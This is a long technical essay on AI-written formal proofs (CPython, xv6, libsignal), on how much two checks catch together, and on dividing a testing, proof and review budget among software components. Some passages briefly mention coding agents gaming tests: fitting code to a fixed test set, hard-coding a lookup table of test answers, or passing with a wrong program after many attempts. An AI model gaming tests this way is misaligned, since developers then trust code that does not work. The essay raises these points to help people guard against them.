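An unfinished proof can still be worthwhile, because attempting it forces the prover to deal with cases that programmers and testers overlook. Andrews and Zhang used Claude Opus 5.5 to copy functions from CPython into Lean line by line. Each copy first had to agree with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. Agents then proved theorems about it, and another agent reviewed the work. By November 2026 they had covered 4,071 functions, or 16% of CPython, and had 418 bug reports. Most concerned small faults, but about 55 described ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

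*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) recounts a quicker version of the same idea, reported by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny asked Opus 5.5 to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave over time. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed faults, including race conditions, where the result depends on which of two operations happens first.

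Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, accept that the faults were real but object to some readers' conclusion that the SDK was now verified. The model had chosen what to formalise and which assumptions to make, and a proof about its Lean version holds for the SDK only if the two behave alike. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes the same limit in work on the Monad blockchain, where proofs can catch a fault in the design but miss one where the program differs from the formal model. Andrews and Zhang's tests reduce this risk, and proofs about machine code avoid it because the theorem is about the code that runs.

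A proof may not need to be formal to help find bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using models to find logic bugs, which break the rules a program should follow but rarely cause a crash. The simplest methods worked best. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) identifies them as reviewing the source code and attempting an informal proof, an argument in words that no program checks.

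In one case, Claude tried to argue that Rust's compiler prevents code without the keyword `unsafe` from using invalid memory. The attempt failed, but it led to a five-line program that reads memory after the computer has freed it. The compiler fault that allows this was more than seven years old. Nobody checked Claude's argument, but anyone can confirm the fault by running the program. Verus relies on the same compiler, so the fault is also in the trusted base of proofs like the one about the Python interpreter, although ordinary code is unlikely to trigger it.

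An informal attempt at a proof that finds no bug is much weaker evidence than a finished proof, because the model may have skipped the case that fails, and there is no kernel to catch the omission.

### How the cost of proofs has changed

For a long time, seL4 was the standard example of how much work a proof takes. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about 23 lines of proof per line of code, and 435 lines of verified code per person-year.

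In September 2025, a benchmark for "vericoding" measured how much of this work models could do. The model receives a formal specification and must write the code and a proof that the verifier accepts. *Can we secure AI with formal methods*, a newsletter, reports success rates of 27% in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny, another language with a built-in verifier. The rates probably differ largely because Dafny and Verus pass most of the reasoning to a solver, while a Lean proof usually needs more explicit guidance. Adding an English description hardly helped. On an older Dafny task, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

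Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that December that proofs suit language models unusually well, because the checker rejects nonsense and the agent can simply try again. The projects of 2026 bear this out:

| Project | Code | Lines of proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, by people | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | 20 person-years |
| xv6, by agents | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 1.6 million | 102 days |
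| 239 entry points, by Claude | About 18,000 instructions in a typical program | About 180 million | A few weeks |

xv6 is a small operating system for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes its proof, which covers the compiled kernel and several processor cores running at once. One theorem concerns what a user sees: after the command `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world", unless it crashes or reports an error. The work exposed 11 faults in xv6.

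The xv6 proof has about 183 lines per machine instruction. OpenNET's figures for the libraries, about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, work out to about 33 lines per instruction. Some of this gap is expected, because proving that a kernel behaves correctly on several cores takes more than proving that a single-threaded program doesn't crash. Secondary accounts also give 630,000 lines of proof for 391 lines of C, or about 1,600 to 1. That ratio overstates the proof needed per line of C if, as seems likely, much of the proof concerns library code linked into the same program.

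Even the total number of lines is uncertain. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a billion lines of Rocq, more than five times OpenNET's figure of 180 million. At the pace of seL4's developers, 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years. But AI-written proofs are far longer than a human reader needs, so line counts exaggerate the gain. Time is a better measure, and it fell from years to weeks or months.

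Calendar time does not include the cost of computing. If a line of proof takes ten tokens and a million tokens cost $25, writing 180 million lines once would cost $45,000, or about $190 per entry point. Failed attempts and the model's reasoning could multiply that cost many times, while generating proof steps with an ordinary program would reduce it.

Writing specifications has not become easier as quickly as writing proofs has. The no-crash theorems needed little new specification for each library because the fuzz tests already existed, but security guarantees need much more. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents at Google DeepMind proved properties of the machine code of libsignal, the library behind the Signal messenger. One is forward secrecy, meaning that a stolen key does not expose earlier messages. The agents generated about 6.5 million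 lines of Lean proof, but people still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions.

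## How much two checks catch together

A second check helps only by catching faults the first one misses, so it can add far less than its own catch rate suggests. When a team planted seven faults in an AI-written Python interpreter, the proof reportedly caught all seven, so adding random testing could not have raised the total.

### Easy faults and hard faults

Suppose fault *i* slips past check A with probability *a*ᵢ and past check B with probability *b*ᵢ. If the two checks work independently on that particular fault, it slips past both with probability *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ. To average this over all faults, write

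*a*ᵢ = *ā* + *d*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ = *b̄* + *e*ᵢ

where *ā* and *b̄* are the average miss rates of the two checks, and *d*ᵢ and *e*ᵢ measure how much harder than average fault *i* is for each of them. Multiplying out gives

*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ = *ā* *b̄* + *ā* *e*ᵢ + *b̄* *d*ᵢ + *d*ᵢ*e*ᵢ

The deviations average to zero, so the two middle terms disappear. The share of faults that pass both checks is therefore

mean of *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ = *ā* *b̄* + mean of *d*ᵢ*e*ᵢ

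The last term is the covariance of the miss rates. It is positive if the same faults tend to be hard for both checks, and negative if the faults that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. The rule comes from *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000), which adapted it from earlier work on running several versions of a program side by side.

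Suppose half the faults are easy for check A and half are hard. Check B has the same strengths as A, and check C has the opposite ones:

| | Easy for A | Hard for A | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| B misses | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| C misses | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| A and B both miss | 1% | 81% | 41% |
| A and C both miss | 9% | 9% | 9% |

If misses were independent across all faults, either pair would miss 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of them. The covariance adds 16 percentage points for A and B and subtracts 16 for A and C. B misses 82% of the faults that A misses, because 90% of those faults are hard ones.

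Repeating one check makes *b*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ, so the covariance becomes the variance of *a*ᵢ. Variance is never negative, so repetition can at best match the independent prediction. Ten checks like A would still miss 17% of the faults, while the independent prediction is 0.1%. A linter gives the same warnings every time it runs on the same code, so running it again catches nothing new.

The formula also works if you weight each fault by how often it makes the program fail. This version matters more to users, because a check may find many faults that rarely cause failures and so hardly change how often the program fails.

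### Inspectors and testers on railway software

Littlewood and colleagues applied the formula to an earlier experiment with computer science students. Each student examined two simulated railway signalling programs, either by inspecting the code or by testing it. Each program contained eight planted faults, taken from those that researchers had seen at real signalling contractors. The final data cover 27 inspectors and 36 testers. Nobody worked in pairs, so the rates for pairs are calculations from the share of people who missed each fault:

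| Faults missed by | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One inspector | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two inspectors | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

On both programs, one inspector and one tester would catch more faults together than two inspectors or two testers, even though inspectors did better than testers. On Program 2, the mixed pair would also catch more than if their misses were independent. Testers missed one of that program's faults 94% of the time, while inspectors missed it only 15% of the time. For another fault, testers missed it 28% of the time and inspectors 81%. Each program had only eight faults, so the difference between the two programs could easily be due to chance.

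There is a general reason to mix checks. For any fault, (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)² is at least zero, so averaging over all faults gives

2 × mean of *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ ≤ mean of *a*ᵢ² + mean of *b*ᵢ²

If running check A twice catches as many faults as running check B twice, running each once catches at least as many, and more unless A and B have the same miss rate on every fault. Running one of each can be worse when one check is much stronger. For example, a check that misses 10% of every kind of fault misses 1% when it runs twice with fresh randomness, but pairing it with a check that misses half of every kind leaves 5%.

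### Programs and models that fail together

Inputs can be hard in the same way that faults can. Knight and Leveson (1986) ran the experiment that Ron and colleagues repeated with coding agents. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, they asked 27 students at two universities to each write a missile-interceptor program from the same specification. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million more.

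Six of the programs never failed, and all but four were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if their failures were independent. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program.

One shared mistake concerned three points on a straight line. A program can detect such a line by checking whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student overlooked one of these cases. One program failed 37 tests for this reason, and another also failed all 37. Knight and Leveson do not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct. They warn against relying on separate development alone to prevent shared faults in critical systems.

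Different coding agents also made the same geometric mistakes. Ron and colleagues traced most of the failures to a condition about the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through them has a radius of 13. Even among pairs of programs in different languages that both failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs.

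Using several models helps somewhat. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages and with three kinds of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then took the majority answer of three programs. Voting raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 90%, which was 43% of the gain that independence would have given. These are the corresponding shares when the three programs had something in common:

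| What varied | Same for all three | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt | 41% | 44% |

No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS 120B, which was right 98% of the time alone and 97% in the strongest pairing. One of the prompts asked for an unconventional solution, but this made little difference to where a model failed.

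It is less clear whether better models will share fewer errors. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite on multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models' wrong answers matched more often, even when the models came from different companies. The two studies measure different things, since two programs can fail the same test with different wrong outputs. For a developer who compares two programs' outputs, matching wrong answers are the greater danger because the comparison won't reveal them.

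The formula also shows when it pays to choose a different model as a checker. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply it to two models that judge the same claims. If the models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, they both accept

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *ρ* is the correlation of their errors, a rescaled covariance between −1 and 1. Suppose each model accepts 20% of the false claims:

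| Change to the pair | Correlation | Both accept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| A less similar checker, equally accurate | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| A more accurate checker that accepts 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

The two correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured, 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another kind of probe, this share was slightly higher across families. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from the same family. The claims were not about code, but the arithmetic applies to any pair of checkers, and it supports the earlier advice to choose a second model at least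 as capable as the first.

### Which faults each check can see

Different tools can differ much more than two models do, because some of them cannot detect certain faults at all. The faults in this table come mostly from the earlier sections:

| Fault | Type checker | Linter or analyser | Tests | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text where the code needs a number | Yes, unless a cast or `any` hides it | Rarely | If a test reaches it | Yes, if the language has types |
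| A visitor's text inside a database command | No | Often | If a test attacks it | If the specification forbids it |
| A cent lost in division | No | No | If the input triggers it and the expected answer is right | If the specification covers the total |
| A write past the end of a buffer | Rarely | Sometimes | Fuzzing often finds it | Yes, if it rules out memory errors |
| Swapped fields in an encryption key | No, if their types match | No | If another implementation supplies the answer | If the specification fixes the order |
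| A lookup table of test answers | No | Rarely | If the inputs are new to the agent | If the specification covers the results |
| A web page without the usual login check | No | If a rule compares pages | If a test visits it logged out | If the specification requires the check |
| A misunderstood request | No | No | Not if the tests share the misunderstanding | Not if the specification shares it |

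A second check adds most when it has a "yes" in a row that the first one misses. A type checker and a linter both miss the lost cent, so using both doesn't protect against it, but adding a property-based test does. Entries that begin with "if" depend on which tests or specification someone chooses, so having the tool is not enough to catch those bugs.

The missing login check comes from *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026), which lists eight kinds of fault that arise when new code does not fit the rest of a project. According to the paper, six of them get past both type checkers and tests, including undeclared settings and packages that do not exist. That is too pessimistic for a well-equipped project, since TypeScript normally reports an import it cannot find. But the paper sensibly proposes a separate detector for each kind of fault, such as one that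 compares every setting the code reads with those the project declares.

No tool in the table reliably catches a misunderstood request. Zhou (2026), in *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements*, notes that conventional static analysers look for defects in the code without checking it against the business requirements. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) reports that some AI-written changes lacked the intended fix or feature but passed every test because no test checked for it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) finds that automatic checkers for Lean theorems also cannot determine whether a formal statement captures the intended mathematics.

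In the formula, such a fault has *a*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ = 1. If 10% of faults are like this, at least 10% will pass however many of these checks a developer adds. Only a check that doesn't rely on the shared description can catch them, such as a customer trying the program or a person comparing a few results with what they wanted.

Some overlap comes from how people use the checks. Hiding the code from the model that writes the tests reduces this overlap without a new tool, and it raised the share of faults caught from 14% to 25%.

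### Checks that supply each other with information

The formula treats the two checks as separate, but the result of one can make the other better. A failed proof, for example, can yield a test. Huang and colleagues describe a function that should return the largest number in a list. In Python, its fault would look like this:

```python
def largest(a):
    result = a[0]
    i = 1
    while i < len(a) - 1:      # stops one item too early
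        if a[i] > result:
            result = a[i]
        i += 1
    return result

assert largest([0, 1]) == 1    # the test that comes from the failed proof
```

The verifier reported only that the postcondition might not hold, although internally it had a counterexample, a list of 11,800 numbers. The team's tool, Proof2Test, obtained more counterexamples until it found one with just two numbers, 0 and 1, and turned this into a test that anyone can run. Producing a test took less than half a second on average across 20 small programs.

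If the generated test passes, the code may be right and the specification incomplete. The developer learns where to look whether the test passes or fails. The test is still useful after the repair because it runs quickly whenever an agent changes the function again. Huang and colleagues also generate tests for correct programs by inserting faults that make the proof fail and collecting the counterexamples.

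A tool can also pass its unfinished work to another tool. *Verification Artifacts in Cooperative Verification* (Beyer and Wehrheim, 2019) describes verifiers that output a description of the part of a program they have already checked. Another program removes that part, and a second verifier checks only the rest. This saves effort, but the second verifier doesn't recheck the first one's work, so a mistake there goes unnoticed. The first verifier can also output a witness, which records the facts behind its verdict, and the second can use it to recheck the result.

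### Planting faults to measure the overlap

A developer can estimate the overlap between two checks on their own code. They start with a version that passes both, plant one fault at a time in a copy, and record which checks catch it. Faults the project has already fixed are good ones to plant, especially any that reached users. Small random edits are easier to produce but leave out whole kinds of fault, such as a missing feature.

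Suppose a developer plants 40 faults and gets these results:

| | Tests catch it | Tests miss it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyser catches it | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Analyser misses it | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Total | 24 | 16 | 40 |

The analyser misses 60% of the 40 faults and the tests miss 40%. If these misses were independent, 24% of the faults would pass both checks, but 12 faults (30%) do, so the covariance is 6 percentage points. The tests catch 60% of all the faults but only half of those the analyser misses, and the second figure is the one to use when deciding whether to add tests to an analyser.

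Forty faults give only a rough estimate. If they were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share that passes both checks would run from about 18% to 45%, so the result is compatible with the checks being independent. The sample is still large enough to show that the tests catch many faults that the other check misses. The 12 faults that passed both are worth reading one by one, because they may have something in common that a new rule or test could catch.

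An AI reviewer or a property-based test can give a different result each time, so it needs several runs per fault. In the planted-error study described earlier, Song ran each kind of review three times on every piece of work. The overlap score for two kinds of review is the number of errors both found divided by the number found by at least one. It was 52% for separate reviews by the same model and 41% for reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Song also found that 14 reviews had crashed or returned unreadable output, and that the original scoring had treated them as reviews that found nothing. Counting such failures separately helps a developer distinguish a tool that crashed from one that missed errors.

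In a fair experiment on agent-written tests, the developer plants the fault first and then has the agent write the tests in its usual way. If the agent writes the tests for correct code and the developer plants the fault afterwards, the expected answers are already right, so the tests look better than they are. To measure how well the tests protect against misunderstandings, the developer has to plant the mistake in the task description, as He and colleagues did with their false sentences.

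Recording faults by kind makes the results reusable. In the railway experiment, a quarter of the faults involved labels for train routes. Inspectors missed 70.4% of these and testers 29.2%, while for the other faults the rates were 33.3% and 54.6%. Multiplying the rates within each kind and averaging gives

0.25 × 0.704 × 0.292 + 0.75 × 0.333 × 0.546 ≈ 18.8%

for one inspector and one tester, almost the same as the 18.9% from all 16 faults individually. If half the faults in a new program involved route labels, the same calculation would give 19.4%.

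This shortcut is less reliable for repeating one check, because it ignores differences between faults of the same kind. For the new program, a calculation from the individual faults shows that two testers would miss about 23%, more than the mixed pair. The shortcut predicts 19.2%, slightly less than the mixed pair. Littlewood and colleagues use that prediction as an example where repeating a check works better, but they also note that the shortcut underestimates how much repeated checks miss.

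## Dividing a fixed budget among the checks

A team that knows which faults get past its checks still has to decide how to divide its correctness budget, which is the fixed amount of human time, computing and money available for checking a piece of software. The team can buy more computing within minutes, but it can't quickly add people who know the code well enough to judge a change.

### What runs out first

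When a model writes the code, human attention is usually the scarce part of the budget. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and estimated that AI coding tools, including autonomous agents, raised the number of commits by 180% but the number of releases by only 30%. Releases probably rose less because people still do much of the work between writing code and releasing it.

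Review is part of that work. One of five practitioners interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (Stolze and Strässle, 2026) said that reviewing an agent's work by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites a figure from Google, where the author of an average change spends about 60 minutes guiding it through review. At the payment company Stripe, agents write more than 1,300 of the changes merged each week, according to the company's *Minions*. At an hour each, those changes would occupy more than 30 people full time.

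Computing often costs less than the time people spend supervising it, even for proofs. Philipp spent about 16 hours supervising the agents that wrote and proved three of his security modules, and paid 150 euros for the models. At 80 euros an hour, his time would have cost more than eight times as much as the models. Long agent runs can make computing the larger expense. Bhati cites a benchmark of very long tasks on which agents used an average of 27.2 million tokens per run.

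### The most valuable next hour

The team should spend its next hour where that hour removes the most expected loss. For one kind of fault in one component, the expected loss is

*p* × *h* × *m*

where *p* is the probability that the component contains the fault, *h* is the harm it would do, and *m* is the chance that the existing checks all miss it. Suppose a billing component has a 20% chance of a fault that would cost $10 million, and the existing checks would miss it half the time. The expected loss is $1 million. If the checks already caught 95% of such faults, it would be $100,000, and the team might do more good elsewhere. Planted faults, as in the previous section, give an estimate of *m*.

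Harm depends on how people use the program, so the number of defects is a poor measure of it. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) distinguishes reducing the number of remaining defects from making the delivered program more reliable. Suppose an online shop receives 99% of its requests at the checkout and 1% at a data export tool. The checkout has one defect, the export tool has ten, and each defect makes 1% of the requests to its module fail. Per 10,000 requests, the checkout defect causes 99 failures and the export tool's defects cause about ten in total, so a team that went by defect count would start with the module that causes fewer failures.

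The harm should also include losses to other people. Kleppmann notes that the harm from bugs often falls on users rather than developers. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore check too little.

The idea of calculating the best division is older than coding agents. *Integrating a Model of Analytical Quality Assurance into the V-Modell XT* (2016) chooses the effort for each way of finding defects so as to maximise the savings minus the direct costs, within a maximum total effort. Bhati's version for coding agents chooses the plan with the highest value of

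*V* − *λC* − *μL* − *νH*

where *V* is the expected value of the finished work, *C* its cost in money and computing, *L* the expected loss from failures, and *H* the human attention it needs. The organisation sets the weights *λ*, *μ* and *ν*. A team short of reviewers would raise *ν*, which favours checks that run without them. Bhati did not test the formula, and lists as an open question whether teams can vary their checks by risk without letting more faults through.

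### Cheap automatic checks first

Suppose two checks cost *c*₁ and *c*₂ per change and reject shares *r*₁ and *r*₂ of the changes, independently of each other. If check 1 runs first and check 2 runs only on the changes that pass, the average cost is

*c*₁ + (1 − *r*₁)*c*₂

The opposite order costs *c*₂ + (1 − *r*₂)*c*₁. Comparing the two shows that check 1 should go first if

*r*₁/*c*₁ > *r*₂/*c*₂

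so the best order starts with the check that rejects the most changes per unit of cost. If a linter takes 5 seconds and rejects 10% of changes, and a test suite takes 20 minutes and rejects 30%, running the linter first takes 1,085 seconds on average. Running the tests first takes about 1,204. A human reviewer costs far more per minute than either and should normally come last, with a change that has already passed the rest.

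Fast checks should also run on every component, including the unimportant ones. A linter that takes five seconds per change uses about 83 minutes of computing time on 1,000 changes. If it saves a developer two hours of searching for one fault, it has saved more time than it used, even without counting the harm the fault would have done. A practitioner interviewed by Stolze and Strässle likewise said that a convention he can check automatically takes him no effort. This is true only if the check rarely raises false alarms, since a person or an agent has to deal with each one.

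Stripe's agents follow this order. According to Stripe, whenever an agent submits its work, a program selects and runs the relevant linters in under five seconds. A server then tests the change with a selection from more than three million tests. If tests fail and there is no automatic repair, the agent gets one more attempt. After a second round of tests, the change goes to a person, whatever the result. Stripe stops there because each round takes computing and time, and later rounds achieve less. The limit also reduces the risk that an agent with many attempts finds a wrong program that passes.

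Feedback from the checks also takes up space in the model's limited context window. The checking programs in Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) leave more room for the task itself by returning only the most relevant error messages when a check fails and a very short message when it succeeds.

An expensive check can be worthwhile at a few well-chosen points. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment in which a model scored several possible next actions before an agent took one. With scoring at every step, the agent solved 76.0% of tasks at 2.32 times the cost. With scoring only at the closeout steps, which made up 4% of all steps, it solved 76.6% at 1.29 times the cost. Checks at regular intervals did not give the same benefit, so the result depended on which steps were checked, not just how many. The experiment used only one model.

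### An invented example with 100 hours

The numbers in this example are invented. A team has 100 hours to test three components, and the expected losses, in thousands of dollars, are 1,000 for A, 200 for B and 50 for C. Ten hours of testing halve a component's loss, so a component that starts with loss *L* has

*L* × 2^(−*t*/10)

left after *t* hours. Each hour removes about 6.7% of the remaining loss. The first hour would therefore remove 67 from A, 13 from B or 3 from C.

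The team should begin with A alone. After 23.2 hours, A's loss is down to 200, the same as B's. The team then divides its time equally between A and B until both reach 50, which takes 20 hours each. It divides the remaining 36.8 hours equally among all three components:

| Plan | Testing A | Testing B | Testing C | Loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 33.3 hours | 33.3 hours | 33.3 hours | 124 |
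| Best split | 55.5 hours | 32.3 hours | 12.3 hours | 64 |
| 60-hour proof of A, then testing | 6.7 hours | 26.7 hours | 6.7 hours | 94.5 |
| 20-hour proof of A, then testing | 20 hours | 40 hours | 20 hours | 37.5 |

An equal split would need about 129 hours to reach the 64 that the best split reaches in 100.

The last two rows assume that a proof cuts A's loss to 5%, from 1,000 to 50, and that the team then tests all three components in the best way. At 60 hours the proof is a poor purchase, because it leaves too little time for B. At 20 hours it beats every plan without a proof. The break-even cost is the testing time that would reduce A's loss by the same factor of 20:

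10 × log₂ 20 ≈ 43 hours

Nobody knows expected losses precisely, but rough estimates are good enough here. If A's true loss were 2,000, the team's split of 55.5, 32.3 and 12.3 hours would leave an expected loss of 85, compared with 81 for the best possible split and 223 for an equal split.

After the best split in the example, one more hour would remove another 1.4, or about $1,400. If an hour of testing costs less than that, the budget is too small and the team should ask for more hours.

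Testing can improve the estimates as well as the code. In *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction*, Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues (2021) consider a web server that must handle at least 92% of requests successfully. If a few tests show only that the true rate is probably between 76% and 98%, the team can't tell whether the server meets the requirement. Their tool, VERACITY, tests components in rounds, choosing the next ones based on how strongly the result depends on each and how much each costs to test. They report that this is more efficient than testing all components equally.

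### When testing stalls or the specification is wrong

The example assumes that testing keeps halving the loss forever. In practice it may stop helping, for instance because the tests and the code rest on the same misunderstanding, or because the fault needs an input nobody would think to try. Suppose testing can't bring A's loss below 100. The team reaches that floor after 33.2 hours and spends the rest on B and C, leaving a total loss of about 120. The 60-hour proof leaves 100, so it is now better than testing alone. The break-even time for the proof rises from 43 hours to about 70.

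An unreliable specification has the opposite effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the specification omits the requirement that matters, in which case the proof leaves A's loss at 1,000. The expected loss after the proof is

0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 145

instead of 50, and if testing has no floor, the break-even cost falls to about 28 hours. A 20-hour proof is still worth buying, but a 30-hour proof is not.

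Reviewing the specification can then be the best use of the next few hours. If five hours of review cut the chance of an omission from 10% to 2%, A's expected loss falls from 145 to 69. Testing would take almost 11 hours to reduce the loss by the same amount. Testing proved code is also useful because it can reveal a mistake in the specification, as it did with Philipp's encoder.

### The dispute over how widely to use proof

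Kleppmann explains that proof has been rare because, for most systems, the expected cost of bugs has been lower than the cost of proving their absence. He expects AI to change this by making proofs much cheaper, and would rather have a model prove its code correct than have people review it. People would then work mainly on specifications, which he considers far easier to write than proofs.

If proving each component in the example took five hours and cut its loss to 5% of the original, proving all three would take 15 hours and leave a total loss of 62.5. That is slightly less than 100 hours of testing would leave, and the team would still have 85 hours to check whatever the proofs didn't cover.

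De Moura calls testing and proof complementary but expects proof to become the stronger option as it takes less work. One reason is that an agent can fit its code to any fixed set of tests. Another is that two components proved to follow the same specification of how they interact will also follow it when combined, whereas components that each pass their own tests may still fail together. To make specifications easier to write, he suggests using a slow, obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one, as in lean-zip.

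*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) goes further and argues that development at AI speed is usable only with machine-checked proofs. Stripe's agents are a counterexample, since the company merges their code every week after tests and human review. De Moura created Lean, and *AI with Authority* was written by someone who has worked on proof systems for decades, so both might be expected to favour proof. But their argument about cost does not depend on who makes it, and the cost of proofs has fallen sharply. Their case is weaker on specifications. De Moura claims that proving exposes wrong assumptions, but this is true only of assumptions that conflict with the specification, and Philipp's swapped encryption fields did not conflict with it.

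Many people who use proof professionally would confine it to critical parts. Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) analysed interviews with 29 practitioners in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*. Of these, 22 named criticality as a key reason to use proof, and 11 said that it works only where the requirements are well defined. Thirteen recommended or reported combining it with other methods, such as testing. Amazon also directs formal and semi-formal methods, including TLA+, at critical services, according to *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services*.

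In the invented example, a proof that cuts the loss to 5% breaks even at 43 hours for A, 39 for B and 23 for C. A team with time for only one 20-hour proof would end with a loss of 37.5 if it chose A and 58 if it chose C.

Twelve of the 29 practitioners also raised the problem of maintaining proofs as the code changes. If a 20-hour proof of A needed five hours of repair after each of five changes, it would take a total of 45 hours. That is more than the break-even time, unless the tests needed similar repairs.

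More than half of the people interviewed had developed verification tools that they use, so their caution is notable. But the interviews took place before the large AI-written proofs of 2026. Eight of the 29 already hoped that AI would help write specifications and proofs, and the effort of writing proofs is now a weaker objection. The difficulties with unclear requirements and changing code remain. Even *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, in which the verification company Galois argues for much wider use, describes verified systems as still rare and expensive.

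A team that uses proof on only some components should carefully test the code around them. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that, over a decade of projects, large verified components stayed free of bugs, but bugs repeatedly appeared in the unverified code connecting them to other software. Developers and users often found these bugs through review and testing.

Others doubt that proof would help with most business software. In *AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, a Hacker News discussion that evakhoury started in December 2025 about Kleppmann's essay, the commenter QuadrupleA listed everyday problems that proof doesn't address. They include confusing screens, outside services that change, and customers who aren't sure what they want. Much of a typical business application also reads and writes a database and calls other companies' services,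 and a proof usually has to assume that these work correctly.

In the example, suppose a specification can describe only 40% of the ways A might lose money. A proof that removes 95% of that part still leaves 62% of the total loss, and its break-even time falls from 43 hours to about seven. For an application like this, better tests or an hour with a customer will often do more good.

However, the relevant 40% is a share of the loss, not of the code. The rules that set refund amounts might be 1% of an online shop's code and still account for much of the money it could lose. In *You Don't Know Jack About Formal Verification*, Graciolli and Amin argue that AI has made proof practical for critical business rules like these. Their claim is narrower than Kleppmann's and is compatible with leaving most of the application unproved.

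The most convincing position is therefore to prove the parts that could do the most harm first, as the practitioners recommend, and to prove others as proof gets cheaper. A team can estimate the cost of the next proof, including the specification and later repairs, and compare it with the cost of the testing it would replace, without settling the dispute for software in general.

### A payment service, a file parser and a dashboard

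Suppose one team is responsible for a service that takes payments and issues refunds, a parser that reads files uploaded by strangers, and a dashboard that shows weekly sales to a dozen colleagues. Agents write all three. Type checkers, linters and existing tests run on every change. The team has 100 hours of human attention for everything else, and might begin with this division:

| Human hours spent on | Payment service | File parser | Dashboard |
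|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and reviewing specifications | 15 | 6 | 2 |
| Supervising proofs | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Checking tests and investigating failures | 22 | 10 | 4 |
| Reading code and trying the program | 15 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 60 | 30 | 10 |

These hours are judgements, not results of the formula, and a team with real estimates of its losses should replace them.

The payment service gets the most time because a fault can take money from many customers before anyone notices. Its rules about amounts are good candidates for proof. *Formal Verification of a Token Sale Launchpad* (2025) describes proofs in Dafny that a refund never exceeds the customer's deposit, and that converting an amount and back loses no more than a fixed amount to rounding. A much simpler rule might look like this:

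```dafny
method Refund(deposit: nat, refunded: nat, amount: nat)
  returns (total: nat)
  requires refunded + amount <= deposit
  ensures total == refunded + amount
  ensures total <= deposit
{
  total := refunded + amount;
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition and the `ensures` lines are the postcondition. The verifier rejects any call in verified code that might refund more than the customer has left.

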